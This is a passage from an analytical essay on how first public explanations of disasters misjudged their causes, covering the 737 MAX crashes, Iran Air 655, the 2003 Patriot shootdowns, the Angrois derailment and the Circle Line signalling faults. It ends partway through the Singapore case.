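During these months Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs, which brought the fleet to 387. The February draft never got through management review. In it, FAA staff wrote that Boeing's information had been so unclear and incomplete that an independent reviewer of the safety assessment could not have fully understood how MCAS worked.

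Although the FAA knew about the software and the basic mechanism within ten days of the first crash, the first public account probably did harm by making an interim measure look sufficient. If the main failures were a badly repaired aircraft and a crew that missed a procedure, reminding pilots of the procedure would protect other flights until the new software was ready. The case for grounding the fleet was much stronger if the main failure was a design that could overwhelm a competent crew after one sensor broke. Nobody can show that a franker account would have led the FAA to ground the fleet, but when the second crash happened, the FAA was relying on pilots to contain a fault it had already decided to remove.

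### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019 a MAX flying from Addis Ababa to Nairobi crashed six minutes after take-off. Its left angle-of-attack sensor was reading about 59 degrees higher than the right one, and MCAS again pushed the nose down.

Other countries grounded the MAX before the United States did. On 11 March the FAA told foreign authorities that it had no data to support conclusions or action. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* says some individual engineers recommended grounding the aircraft because the two accidents looked alike, citing an inspector general's report. But AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, on the same report, says the FAA waited for more detailed data and did not override an internal recommendation. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) dates the grounding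 order to 13 March. Boeing and the FAA had set aside that day for the simulator tests.

On 4 April, Boeing (2019) apologised for the lives lost in both accidents. However, the House committee cites press reports from April and May in which Boeing's chief executive and the FAA faulted the pilots' actions.

### The findings on Flight 610

The NTSB, which took part in the Indonesian investigation, published seven recommendations in September 2019. It said the assumptions Boeing used to certify the MAX did not match the experience of crews who faced "multiple alarms and alerts at the same time". Boeing had assumed that pilots would correct an unwanted MCAS activation within four seconds, but had not accounted for the stick shaker and the other warnings that the same bad sensor would set off. The NTSB added that it had not analysed the pilots' actions, which it left to the Indonesian and Ethiopian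 investigators.

In its final report of 25 October 2019, KNKT judged the design and certification of MCAS inadequate and noted that neither the flight manual nor crew training had covered the system. Investigators also told the victims' families that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

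KNKT also found that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after the earlier faults and that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs, as South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reported. The pilots' training records were mixed. An examiner noted in 2016 that the first officer had difficulty controlling the aircraft in manual flight, and another wrote in 2017 that the captain needed to improve his teamwork in the cockpit.

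Boeing was right in November 2018 that maintenance and crew actions mattered, but it gave them too much weight because it left out MCAS, the software that connected them. A miscalibrated sensor should not be able to force an airliner into a dive, and the pilots were fighting software that Boeing had chosen not to disclose. Boeing (2019) later redesigned MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once and has limited authority over the stabilizer.

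### The dispute over the Ethiopian report

Ethiopia's accident investigators published their final report on Flight 302 in December 2022. They said the probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS after a wrong sensor reading, and described the activation as "unrecoverable". This time, critics objected that the investigators had blamed the aircraft too much.

The NTSB said the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. It complained in its December announcement that their report had changed significantly since the last draft it had seen, and in January 2023 the NTSB (2023) released further comments on several findings. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the NTSB believed that the crew's response, their handling of engine thrust and the airline's training had also contributed to the crash.

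France's air accident investigation bureau, the BEA, made similar objections. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, both agencies said the Ethiopian investigators had ignored or suppressed information from the flight recorders. The magazine accepted that design and certification mistakes had created the conditions for the crash, but reported that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had played an even greater role.

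The NTSB was probably not protecting Boeing, even though it is an agency of the country that built and certified the MAX. In 2019 it had criticised Boeing's design for relying on assumptions about pilots' reactions that had not been properly tested. If the NTSB and the BEA are right, the Ethiopian investigators did not examine this crew's reactions closely enough either. A closer examination would not have excused MCAS, but it might have shown what training and which warnings would help the next crew deal with a failure that nobody had prepared them for.

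## Iran Air Flight 655 and the Patriot shootdowns: who misread the radar

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew took the airliner for a fighter, even though the ship's computers had accurate readings of it, unlike the 737 MAX software, which acted on a false one. The Pentagon first said the aircraft had behaved like an attacker. The ship's data tapes showed that it had not, and the Navy's investigation then attributed the crew's mistake largely to stress. A third explanation, that the ship's displays made the mistake easy to make and hard to catch, deserves at least as much weight, and much of the evidence for it is in the Navy's report.

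In 2003, by contrast, software in US Army Patriot missile batteries mistook two friendly aircraft for missiles, and the crews trusted it.

### What the crew could see

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles. The computers give each aircraft a track number, and operators select a track to learn more about it. The operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one on radar. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, described the equipment in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

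Captain Will Rogers and his senior officers relied mainly on four screens, each 42 inches square, that showed the area as a flat map. A symbol marked each track, and operators could attach a short label such as "F-14". The screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer had to select the track and find its altitude on a text readout at his console, among the course, speed, bearing, range and several other values. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, he had to remember one altitude and compare it with the next.

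The crew's other main clue was the transponder, a device on the aircraft that answers a radio query with a code. Armed forces call this system IFF, for "identification friend or foe". Modes I and II are for military aircraft, Mode III is the civilian mode, and Mode IV is an encrypted military one. A Mode II reply therefore suggests a military aircraft, but a Mode III reply is only weak evidence of a civilian one, because military aircraft can also send it, and Iranian ones sometimes did while flying along airline routes.

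### Seven minutes

Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters there, and American intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The Vincennes and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, were already fighting Iranian gunboats.

An operator on the Vincennes selected the new track as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His transponder equipment received replies from only one area at a time, and he had to move that area by hand to follow the aircraft. While the area was still set to Bandar Abbas, a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s appeared on his display. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far.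 The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen.

The ship broadcast warnings on the military and civilian distress frequencies. The airliner's pilot was busy climbing and talking to two air traffic control centres, and probably wasn't listening to the civilian frequency. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were for. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. At about the same time, one of the ship's guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring another gun to bear on the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks.

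When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, operators started telling Rogers that it was descending. He had known of a possible threat for less than four minutes. He fired two missiles, which hit the aircraft eight miles from the ship.

### The Pentagon's briefing and the ship's tapes

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed the press that afternoon. He promised a full investigation but said that, based on the information available, the commanders had fired in self-defence (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The table compares the details he gave, as reported in the Los Angeles Times and Time's *Terrible Tragedy*, with the ship's recorded data. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* made a similar comparison when Fogarty's report came out.

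| | Crowe's briefing, 3 July | Recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet and descending | Climbing throughout, from take-off to 13,500 feet at impact |
| Speed | About 450 knots | About 385 knots at missile launch |
| Position | Four or five miles outside any air corridor | Inside a corridor 20 nautical miles wide, 3.4 miles from its centre line |
| Transponder | "Electronic indications" of an F-14 | Mode III code 6760 only |

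All four details were wrong, and each made the airliner look more like an attacker. Crowe got them from the Vincennes, which had reported an F-14 at 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots and sending the Mode II code. One operator also remembered the figure of 7,800 feet. Fogarty compared his memory with the tapes and found that the aircraft had been at that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, while it was falling into the sea. The figure in the ship's report probably came from the same moment, which would mean that the altitude treated as evidence of an attack was recorded after the airliner had been hit.

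The mistake about the corridor may also have had an ordinary cause. The large screen in front of the officer advising Rogers on air threats showed the 20-mile-wide corridor as a single line. Rogers also believed that airliners nearly always kept to the centre, so an aircraft more than three miles to one side looked out of place to him.

A naval laboratory in Virginia received the tapes on 6 July and sent its first results on 8 and 9 July. On 11 July Stars and Stripes (1988), a newspaper for the US armed forces, still carried a graphic showing the aircraft descending and four to five miles off course. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Crowe released the findings only in August. In ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), a collection of diplomats' memories, the American diplomat John Buche recalled that the government had been in "full damage-control mode".

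There is little reason to doubt the tapes. The laboratory found the radar data excellent, and the crew of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, also saw the aircraft climbing and sending a Mode III code. Some of them thought it was carrying pilgrims. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, their captain correctly judged it to be an airliner but did not tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis gave the cruiser a better picture than he had.

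### Fogarty's explanation

The crew's memories differed so much from the tapes that Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their advice, he concluded that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role.

He applied this mainly to the tactical information coordinator, an operator who passed reports to the officers over an internal voice circuit. After hearing that the aircraft was an F-14, the coordinator apparently distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which the Navy's medical experts called "scenario fulfillment". He reported on the aircraft whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. According to the tapes, the altitude on his readout was rising the whole time. Three others supported his claim that it was falling, but they may not have reached that view independently.

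Fogarty also suggested, more simply, that the coordinator might have called out the aircraft's range and been misunderstood, or might have confused range with altitude on his crowded readout. As an aircraft climbs towards a ship, its range falls while its altitude rises, so either mistake would have produced convincing reports of a descent. Psychological explanations are hard to test after the event, and a mix-up between two numbers assumes much less about the coordinator's state of mind.

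Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report "may have been pivotal". He censured the air-warfare officer who had passed it to Rogers without checking his own readout. Crowe doubted that altitude had determined Rogers's decision, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He recommended withdrawing the censure, and Carlucci agreed. Crowe also held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight.

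Crowe was right that the unanswered warnings and the direct course would have worried any captain. But he was reviewing an inquiry that had contradicted his briefing, and his argument made the errors in that briefing seem less important. Fogarty wrote that altitude was one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent.

Fogarty worked for Crist, so he was not independent. This makes his findings on the flight path more credible, because they embarrassed his own chain of command, but it makes his finding that nobody had been negligent somewhat less credible.

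### The case against the displays

Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". He added that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. After Fogarty's findings leaked, *Time* ran the headline *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

But equipment that works as designed can still be poorly designed. Fogarty recommended looking at ways to show altitude on the large screens and to make the transponder query follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the Navy to consider displaying whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. After he and Carlucci watched a partial reconstruction on a mock-up of the system, he wrote that a captain needed some way to separate crucial information from the rest. Carlucci announced changes to the displays, along with psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus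 Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

These recommendations amount to a substantial concession to the critics. The "F-14" label probably came from a query that had stayed pointed at the airport. Nobody challenged the mistaken reports of a descent in the last 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire, partly because nobody could see at a glance on a large screen that the aircraft was climbing. A careful officer could have overcome either problem, but this crew was also fighting gunboats.

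The track numbers may have caused a further mix-up. When two ships share radar data, the same aircraft can have two numbers until the system detects the duplicate and keeps one. The Vincennes first tracked Flight 655 as 4474. The system then switched to USS Sides's number for the flight, 4131, and gave 4474 to a US Navy jet far away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet that now had that number.

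The tapes offer some support for this. They show that in the last minutes before the launch, an operator on the Vincennes selected 4474 for five seconds. That number then belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Flight 655 never flew that fast while the ship was tracking it before the launch, yet Crowe told the press that its speed was "about 450 knots". *The Vicennes incident*, a paper held by the Naval Postgraduate School, also examines the swapped numbers as a possible source of the false descent.

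Fogarty ruled out a related fault, in which two aircraft have the same track number at once, but someone could still have asked about the airliner by its old number. The tapes did not record what Rogers and his closest advisers selected on their own consoles, so nobody can check directly. The number swap also cannot explain everything, because the coordinator had the right altitude at 15 miles and then kept reporting a descent. The displays made false reports much harder to catch, though they probably did not produce all of them.

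Investigators can easily mistake a design problem of this kind for human error. A data tape records the values the computers held, but not how hard it was to find one while the ship was heeling and people were shouting. Because the equipment did not fail, the tape shows no fault. When investigators compare it with the crew's testimony, each difference therefore looks like somebody's mistake.

### Where the ship was

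While Flight 655 was approaching, the Vincennes broadcast that it was in international waters. In 1992, John Barry and Roger Charles challenged the official account in a *Newsweek* article headlined "Sea of Lies". The Pentagon had at first denied that the ship was in Iranian waters, but *Assumed Hostile* (Huynh, 2003) says a map made from the ship's own Aegis data showed that it was.

Huynh's paper is a student case study and would be weak evidence on its own, but Fogarty's figures support the same conclusion. They place the wreckage 6.5 miles east of the Iranian island of Hengam, and the ship up to eight miles south of the aircraft when the missiles hit. That puts the ship roughly ten miles from the island, within the 12 miles of sea that Iran claims.

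The ship's position weakens Crowe's case for blaming Iran, which rested on the claim that the Iranians had started the fight at sea. If the cruiser had followed the gunboats into Iranian waters, the United States had helped create the danger in which Rogers had to decide whether to fire. The position is irrelevant to why the crew misidentified the aircraft.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army used Patriot batteries to shoot down ballistic missiles. The batteries could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. On 22 March a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April another Patriot hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004).

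The first official account of the Tornado shootdown, in the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq*, correctly stated that a Patriot battery had engaged the aircraft but gave no reason. Meanwhile, the press widely praised the Patriot's accuracy. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) quotes Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information warning that much about the system's performance was still unknown.

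The British board of inquiry published its findings in May 2004, in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Tornado had just begun its descent when the Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The crew queried its transponder, got no reply and fired. They had about a minute to decide, and they followed their rules of engagement. The board named several contributory factors:

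- **Classification rules.** The software's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- **Identification equipment.** The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure, that produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode I, the unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
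- **Isolation.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
- **Training.** The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. Had this crew waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

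The board also criticised the rules of engagement, the planning of air routes and the instructions for flying without a working transponder. It did not rank these factors. Ivor Caplin, the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said in his written statement that no single cause was to blame (Caplin 2004). A week later, The Register reported on the findings and described a "system error" against a background of "inexperienced US troops". But the board had found that the crew was fully trained. The training had covered generic threats, not Iraqi ones or how to spot a false alarm.

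A separate US Central Command report described the shot as "perceived self-defence, in accordance with existing procedures", according to FlightGlobal. This was also true and explained the crew's decision, but not why the procedures had led them to kill two allies.

### When trusting the computer is the mistake

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, examined both Patriot shootdowns. It found that the software had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, but warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes.

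The board named three main shortfalls. Mode IV, the encrypted transponder system, had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises before the war. The various air defence systems shared too little information, so a battery could be isolated. The Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust its software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights.

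Trusting the software was dangerous because friendly flights far outnumbered missiles. If it had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, it would have produced as many false alarms as there were real missiles. A crew told to believe every alarm would then have been wrong half the time, even though the software classified almost every flight correctly. The board recommended giving operators more control.

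On the Vincennes, Rogers would have done better to rely on his computers, which had the right altitude and transponder code, than on the people around him. The Patriot crews, by contrast, needed more reason to doubt their computers. "Operator error" could describe both the officer who did not check his readout and the crew who believed their display, but the remedies are different. The Vincennes needed a screen that showed the altitude and code clearly, while the Patriot crews needed software with stricter rules for classifying targets and enough outside information to question its results.

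### Kuwait, March 2026

US Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced on 2 March that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters the day before. All six crew members survived. Two days later, the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026). Janes called the claim uncorroborated.

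The two accounts may not conflict, since fighters are part of a country's air defences. Without an official finding on who fired and why, the case is not evidence of a misassigned cause. In December, the Associated Press report *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) still attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. It also covered a new case, in which another American aircraft had brought down a US F-16. Iranian officials had given that explanation before Central Command did. The Pentagon also announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting", which puts the focus on the person who aimed, even if the software or the transponder may have contributed.

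## Santiago de Compostela, 2013: a driver blamed where automatic protection was missing

On the evening of 24 July 2013, an express train from Madrid derailed at 179 km/h on a curve with an 80 km/h limit at Angrois, on the edge of Santiago de Compostela in north-western Spain. The official investigators counted 80 deaths, including one that the train company reported later, while a criminal court subsequently counted 79.

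In the 737 MAX and Patriot cases, software did the wrong thing, but at Angrois the driver missed his braking point and no software was in place to slow the train. The first public accounts were right about the driver's error but treated the missing protection as background.

### A phone call of 100 seconds

Francisco José Garzón had taken over the train at Ourense and knew the line. He normally started braking at a signal 3.6 km before the curve, about 65 seconds away at 200 km/h. Spain's Railway Accidents Investigation Commission reconstructed the last minutes in its *Final Report on Serious Railway Accident No 0054/2013* (2014), using the train's recorder, which had also picked up the sound in the cab.

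About 6 km before the curve, Garzón answered a call from the conductor on his company phone. The conductor asked whether the train could use the track nearest the station building at a later stop, so that a family would not have to cross the rails. Garzón told him three times that the train would fit on either track. They talked for 100 seconds, while the train passed the braking point and went through one tunnel and into another.

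Garzón applied the emergency brake four seconds after his last words on the phone, when the train was 219 metres from the curve. At the rate it then slowed, it would have needed roughly 1.3 km to get down to 80 km/h.

Every signal the driver passed was green, but green meant only that the track ahead was free, whatever his speed. His timetable listed the 80 km/h limit, but no trackside sign warned of it in advance, and the sign marking it stood 45 metres into the curve.

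### ERTMS and ASFA

Automatic train protection brakes a train when its driver fails to. The newer kind on this line was the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS). Transponders on the track, called balises, send the train's computer the speed limits ahead and the distances to them. The computer continuously compares the train's speed with the highest speed from which it could still slow down in time, and brakes if the train is going faster.

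ASFA, the older Spanish system, acts mainly at signals. A balise triggers a sound in the cab, and the system can brake the train if the driver ignores a restrictive signal. The digital version on Garzón's train also had an overall speed ceiling, and its alarm had sounded twice that evening when he went slightly over 200 km/h. But it did not check his speed against the limit on the curve, so it did not brake when the signals were green and his speed was just under 200.

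ASFA could have protected the curve if Adif, the state company that runs the tracks, had put balises in front of it. Adif's rules called for balises at temporary speed limits, such as those for track repairs, but not at permanent ones like the limit on this curve, which was 120 km/h lower than the limit before it.

ERTMS was missing for two separate reasons:

- **On the track.** The original plan extended ERTMS to Santiago station. During construction, the ministry approved a switch from standard to Iberian track gauge, the wider spacing of rails used in most of Spain, so that trains could continue onto existing lines. The junction at Angrois then came under the station's older signalling, and ERTMS ended about 4.2 km before the curve.
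- **On the train.** Bombardier had made the train's ERTMS equipment and Thales the equipment on the track, and the two versions were not fully compatible. Trains leaving Ourense could miss the first balises and run a fifth of the line with neither full ERTMS supervision nor ASFA. In June 2012, after a week of service, the state train company Renfe asked to run this type of train on ASFA alone, and Adif agreed two days later.

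Switching ERTMS off was defensible because the fault was itself dangerous. But the stopgap had lasted 13 months by the time of the crash, and the manufacturer's fix was still under study in March 2014.

### The first weeks

The next day, sources in the investigation were already pointing to excess speed as the main cause, according to La Marea's *80 muertos y más de 100 heridos tras descarrilar un tren* (2013). On 28 July, Euro Weekly News (2013) reported that Adif's president, Gonzalo Ferre, had said the driver should have started braking four kilometres before the curve. It also reported a claim that all the train's safety systems were working. Renfe's president, Julio Gómez-Pomar, said that the crash "is not an accident of the Spanish high-speed system".

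Ferre was right about the braking. The claim about safety systems was misleading, because the train had been running without the system that supervises speed continuously. Gómez-Pomar's statement was true only in the narrow sense that the curve lay where the new line joined the old network, but passengers had arrived there at 200 km/h on a line built for high speed.

Both companies also had money at stake. According to Revista Ferroviária's *Adif and Renfe minimize the accident in Spain*, they belonged to a consortium bidding for a high-speed railway in Brazil, and the tender required evidence that the train company had not helped run a high-speed system with a fatal accident in the previous five years. Ferre called this "the least of our problems". La Marea accused many news outlets of blaming the driver alone to protect the reputation of Spanish high-speed rail. The tender shows that the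 companies had a motive, but it doesn't show that the motive affected what they said.

Garzón had given a fuller account within six minutes of the derailment. Still trapped in the cab, he told the control centre that he should have taken the curve at 80 km/h and had taken it at 190, and that he had already warned someone in safety that the curve was dangerous. Four days later he told a judge that slowing down "all depends on me having to know" where to do it. He also admitted that the signs had been enough for him.

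Officials, meanwhile, moved quickly to add protection. On 30 July the investigation commission recommended signs and ASFA balises at large speed drops. The minister responsible for railways included both in a list of 20 measures she took to parliament on 9 August, and four days later Adif put up new signs near the curve. Adif eventually identified 375 significant speed changes on its network, and by March 2014 the 122 most urgent had both signs and balises. At a parliamentary hearing in August 2013, Ferre also disclosed that the stretch had been planned as high-speed track, according to The Irish Times' *Railway safety under review after fatal Galicia crash*.

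### Earlier warnings

On 26 December 2011, sixteen days after the line opened, a senior Renfe driver reported to his manager in writing that the handover from ERTMS to ASFA could trigger emergency braking. He also reported that the speed limit dropped suddenly to 80 km/h at Angrois, with no advance notice from the signals and no ERTMS cover. He suggested asking for permanent speed signs.

Renfe passed the first problem to Adif, which responded within weeks with a temporary speed limit. The Railway Accidents Investigation Commission found no record that the second reached Adif, although at least nine people at Renfe could have known about it. Because the curve complied with the rules, the senior driver and his manager settled for extra training. This mistake is easy to make because an unwanted emergency stop gets noticed at once, whereas a dangerous curve causes no trouble as long as every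 driver remembers it.

The line's safety case, the file meant to show that the signalling was safe, also noted that ASFA did not supervise speed on board and that drivers had to follow the speed table themselves. The engineers listed this as a risk "exported to the driver".

Renfe's former safety director, Antonio Lanchares, testified at the criminal trial that his company had proposed balises at such speed drops as early as 2008, according to Metropolitano. He had an interest in blaming Adif, but the accident record supports his concern. Between 2008 and January 2013, the commission investigated six derailments of trains speeding on curves with permanent limits. None of those curves had ASFA balises.

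### An investigation with Adif and Renfe on the team

The commission's final report of May 2014 gave excessive speed as the cause and stated that the driver had broken the speed limit set in the timetable. It named the phone call as the only contributory cause. It mentioned the missing automatic protection only in the discussion and the recommendations.

The commission left ERTMS out of the causes for two reasons. Extending it to Santiago would not have stopped this train, because the train's own ERTMS equipment was off. Turning that equipment on would not have limited the train's speed on the curve, because coverage on the track ended too early. Both statements are true, but each rules out one gap as a cause only because the other existed. If both gaps had been closed, ERTMS would have slowed the train. ICAO's "what if" test has the same weakness when investigators apply it to one missing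 safeguard at a time.

Neither reason applies to ASFA balises, which the train could already read. The commission also conceded that if ERTMS had been working, Garzón would have had to press a button when leaving its coverage to keep the train from braking. He would have reached that point about half a minute into the call, so the prompt to press the button might have reminded him where he was.

The investigators' independence was doubtful. The safety directors of Adif and Renfe were on the team, although Adif's safety directorate had certified the line in 2011. Ineco, a state-owned consultancy that had written the independent assessment of the line's signalling, supported the investigation. Global Railway Review noted that European rules did not allow such involvement.

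A study for the judicial investigation concluded in 2015 that the lack of a working ERTMS on the train was a major contributing factor, according to Railway Technology. In 2016 the European Union's rail agency found that Spain had not investigated the accident "in an independent manner", as Railway Pro's *Spain* reported. The agency also criticised the commission for not addressing the root causes.

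The commission, known by its Spanish initials, CIAF, replied in its *Comunicado de la Comisión de Investigación de Accidentes Ferroviarios* (2016) that the minister had appointed its members according to law and that all had declared their independence in writing. But people from the companies under investigation had done part of the work, so the members' independence does not settle whether the investigation was independent. In February 2024 the commission declined to reopen the case for lack of new evidence, according to the parliamentary question *Spain’s CIAF rules out an independent investigation into the Angrois accident* (European Parliament, 2024).

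### Two convictions, then one

On 26 July 2024 Judge Elena Fernández Currás convicted both Garzón and Andrés Cortabitarte, Adif's former head of operating safety. She sentenced each to two and a half years in prison, according to Railvolution's *Verdict reached on Angrois derailment* (2024). The prosecution had begun the trial seeking equal treatment for the two men but at the last moment supported acquitting Cortabitarte, according to Praza Pública's *Dúas xuízas dan a última palabra sobre Angrois* (2026).

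In January 2026 the provincial court in A Coruña acquitted Cortabitarte and upheld Garzón's conviction. *Non foi só erro humano, pero só un home foi condenado* (2026), published by the Galician news site Praza Pública, explains that the courts found safety flaws on the line but could not attribute them to the only Adif official who had stood trial. Several judges had complained that the company's structure and the railway rules were so fragmented that responsibility was hard to establish. Garzón's mistake was much easier to attribute to one person than safety flaws left by several organisations.

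Fernández Currás has since supported a partial pardon for Garzón. She still maintains that the curve was unsafe and points out that the appeal court left her findings of fact about Adif unchanged (Pablo González, 2026, *La jueza que condenó al maquinista del Alvia apoya ahora su indulto*). On 15 October 2026 a judge suspended Garzón's prison sentence until the government decides on the pardon (David González, 2026, *La jueza frena el ingreso en prisión del maquinista del Alvia*). The victims' association regretted that after 13 years nobody was responsible (Pérez Vilar, 2026, *El maquinista de Angrois recibe «con tranquilidad» la suspensión de su entrada*).

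### A driver's duty and a foreseeable lapse

There is a serious case for treating Garzón as the main cause. Knowing where to brake is a central part of a train driver's job. He had driven the route many times, his timetable showed the speed limit, and his brakes had no fault. About 90 trains a week used the line in both directions, so roughly 3,800 had probably reached the curve from Ourense since the line opened. Their drivers had slowed down without ERTMS or a warning sign. Garzón also spent 100 seconds on a call about a platform, although a company leaflet advised drivers to keep calls short.

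But the same figure supports the case for automatic protection. One lapse in 3,800 approaches is a low rate for a person doing a repetitive task, and more training was unlikely to bring it to zero. Garzón had to answer his phone, because the train manager might have been reporting a fire. Railways already assume that drivers make such mistakes, which is why ASFA can stop a train that passes a red signal. By the same logic, the line should have had protection against a driver missing a 120 km/h drop in the speed limit, especially since this required only a few signs and balises.

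The second argument better explains why so many people died. Garzón's duty explains why he can be guilty, but not why his mistake was enough to derail the train. The first account had its facts right but gave too little weight to the missing protection. The 2015 study and the 2024 judgment both treated it as a major part of the explanation, and the acquittal on appeal did not overturn that. But the official investigators never listed it among the causes, so its weight is still partly in dispute.

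Praza Pública's *Outro accidente na alta velocidade* (2026) reports that their recommendations were not fully carried out until 2023. In October 2026, a collision between two trains at Urda, in central Spain, killed 69 people. The transport minister, Óscar Puente, soon focused on an "inexplicable" order from the control centre that had let one train continue at normal speed towards another stopped on the same track. Praza Pública compared this with the early focus on Garzón. The comparison may prove unfair, since investigators are still examining both equipment faults and the instructions staff gave.

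## Singapore's Circle Line, 2016: outside interference suspected, one faulty train found

The automatic brakes on Singapore's Circle Line, a driverless metro, kept stopping trains that were in no danger. SMRT, which runs the line, logged 259 of these emergency stops between August and November 2016. SMRT and the Land Transport Authority (LTA), the government agency responsible for the railway, suspected that a radio signal from outside the railway was the cause, but the signal was coming from one of the line's own trains.

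These were incidents rather than accidents. The worst harm reported seems to have been a woman fainting in a stalled train, according to one commuter's claim in Coconuts' *LTA may cut mobile network signals along Circle Line*.

### Why a lost signal stops a train

The Circle Line uses a "moving block" signalling system. Each train reports its position by radio to equipment beside the track, which calculates how far the train behind can go and still stop safely. This limit moves forward with the train ahead, so trains can run closer together than under traditional signalling, which divides the track into fixed sections and lets only one train into each at a time. The equipment is part of the Urbalis range from the French manufacturer Alstom (2017).

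If the radio link fails, the trackside equipment has no up-to-date position for the train, and the train has no up-to-date limit. There is no driver to watch the track, so the safe response is to stop. *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Chee Hong Tat to Parliamentary Questions* (Chee, 2025) explains that a Circle Line train brakes when it loses contact, and that other trains near it also stop. In February 2025, one lost connection halted 17 trains.

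This design protects passengers well but makes faults hard to trace, because a train that loses contact brakes whether its own radio has failed or another transmitter has interfered with the signal. In 2016 SMRT could find nothing wrong with the affected trains or the signal transmitters, according to London Reconnections' *From Rail to Road*.

### Suspicion falls on mobile phones

The trouble began on 28 August. By 2 September trains had lost contact about 200 times, according to an LTA statement quoted in Coconuts' *A train with faulty signalling hardware was the reason behind Circle Line's* repeated disruptions. SMRT and the LTA tested one suspect after another, as The Straits Times' *Meet the defence engineers who cracked the mysterious Circle Line case* (2016) and Malay Mail (2016) reported:

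| Suspect | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A recent software update | SMRT went back to the earlier version | The faults continued |
| Mobile phone signals | The authorities had signals switched off along part of the line on 2 September | The faults stopped before the test could show anything |
| Mobile phone signals again | Operators suspended service along the line on 3 and 4 November | The faults continued |

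On 21 September the LTA and SMRT said they had not found the source of the interference. Interference Technology's *Mystery signal disrupts Singapore train* reported that the two organisations planned to install spectrum analysers in the tunnels to detect radio signals and show their frequencies. They would also study whether electromagnetic shields could protect the trains.

The faults returned in the morning rush hour of 2 November. Several trains stopped between stations, and SMRT staff had to reach them and drive them to the platforms manually. In a joint statement that day, which a blog reposted as *LTA & SMRT* (2017), the LTA and SMRT described the new faults as similar to September's, when "an interfering signal could have disrupted the communications". They added that investigators had not conclusively established the source.

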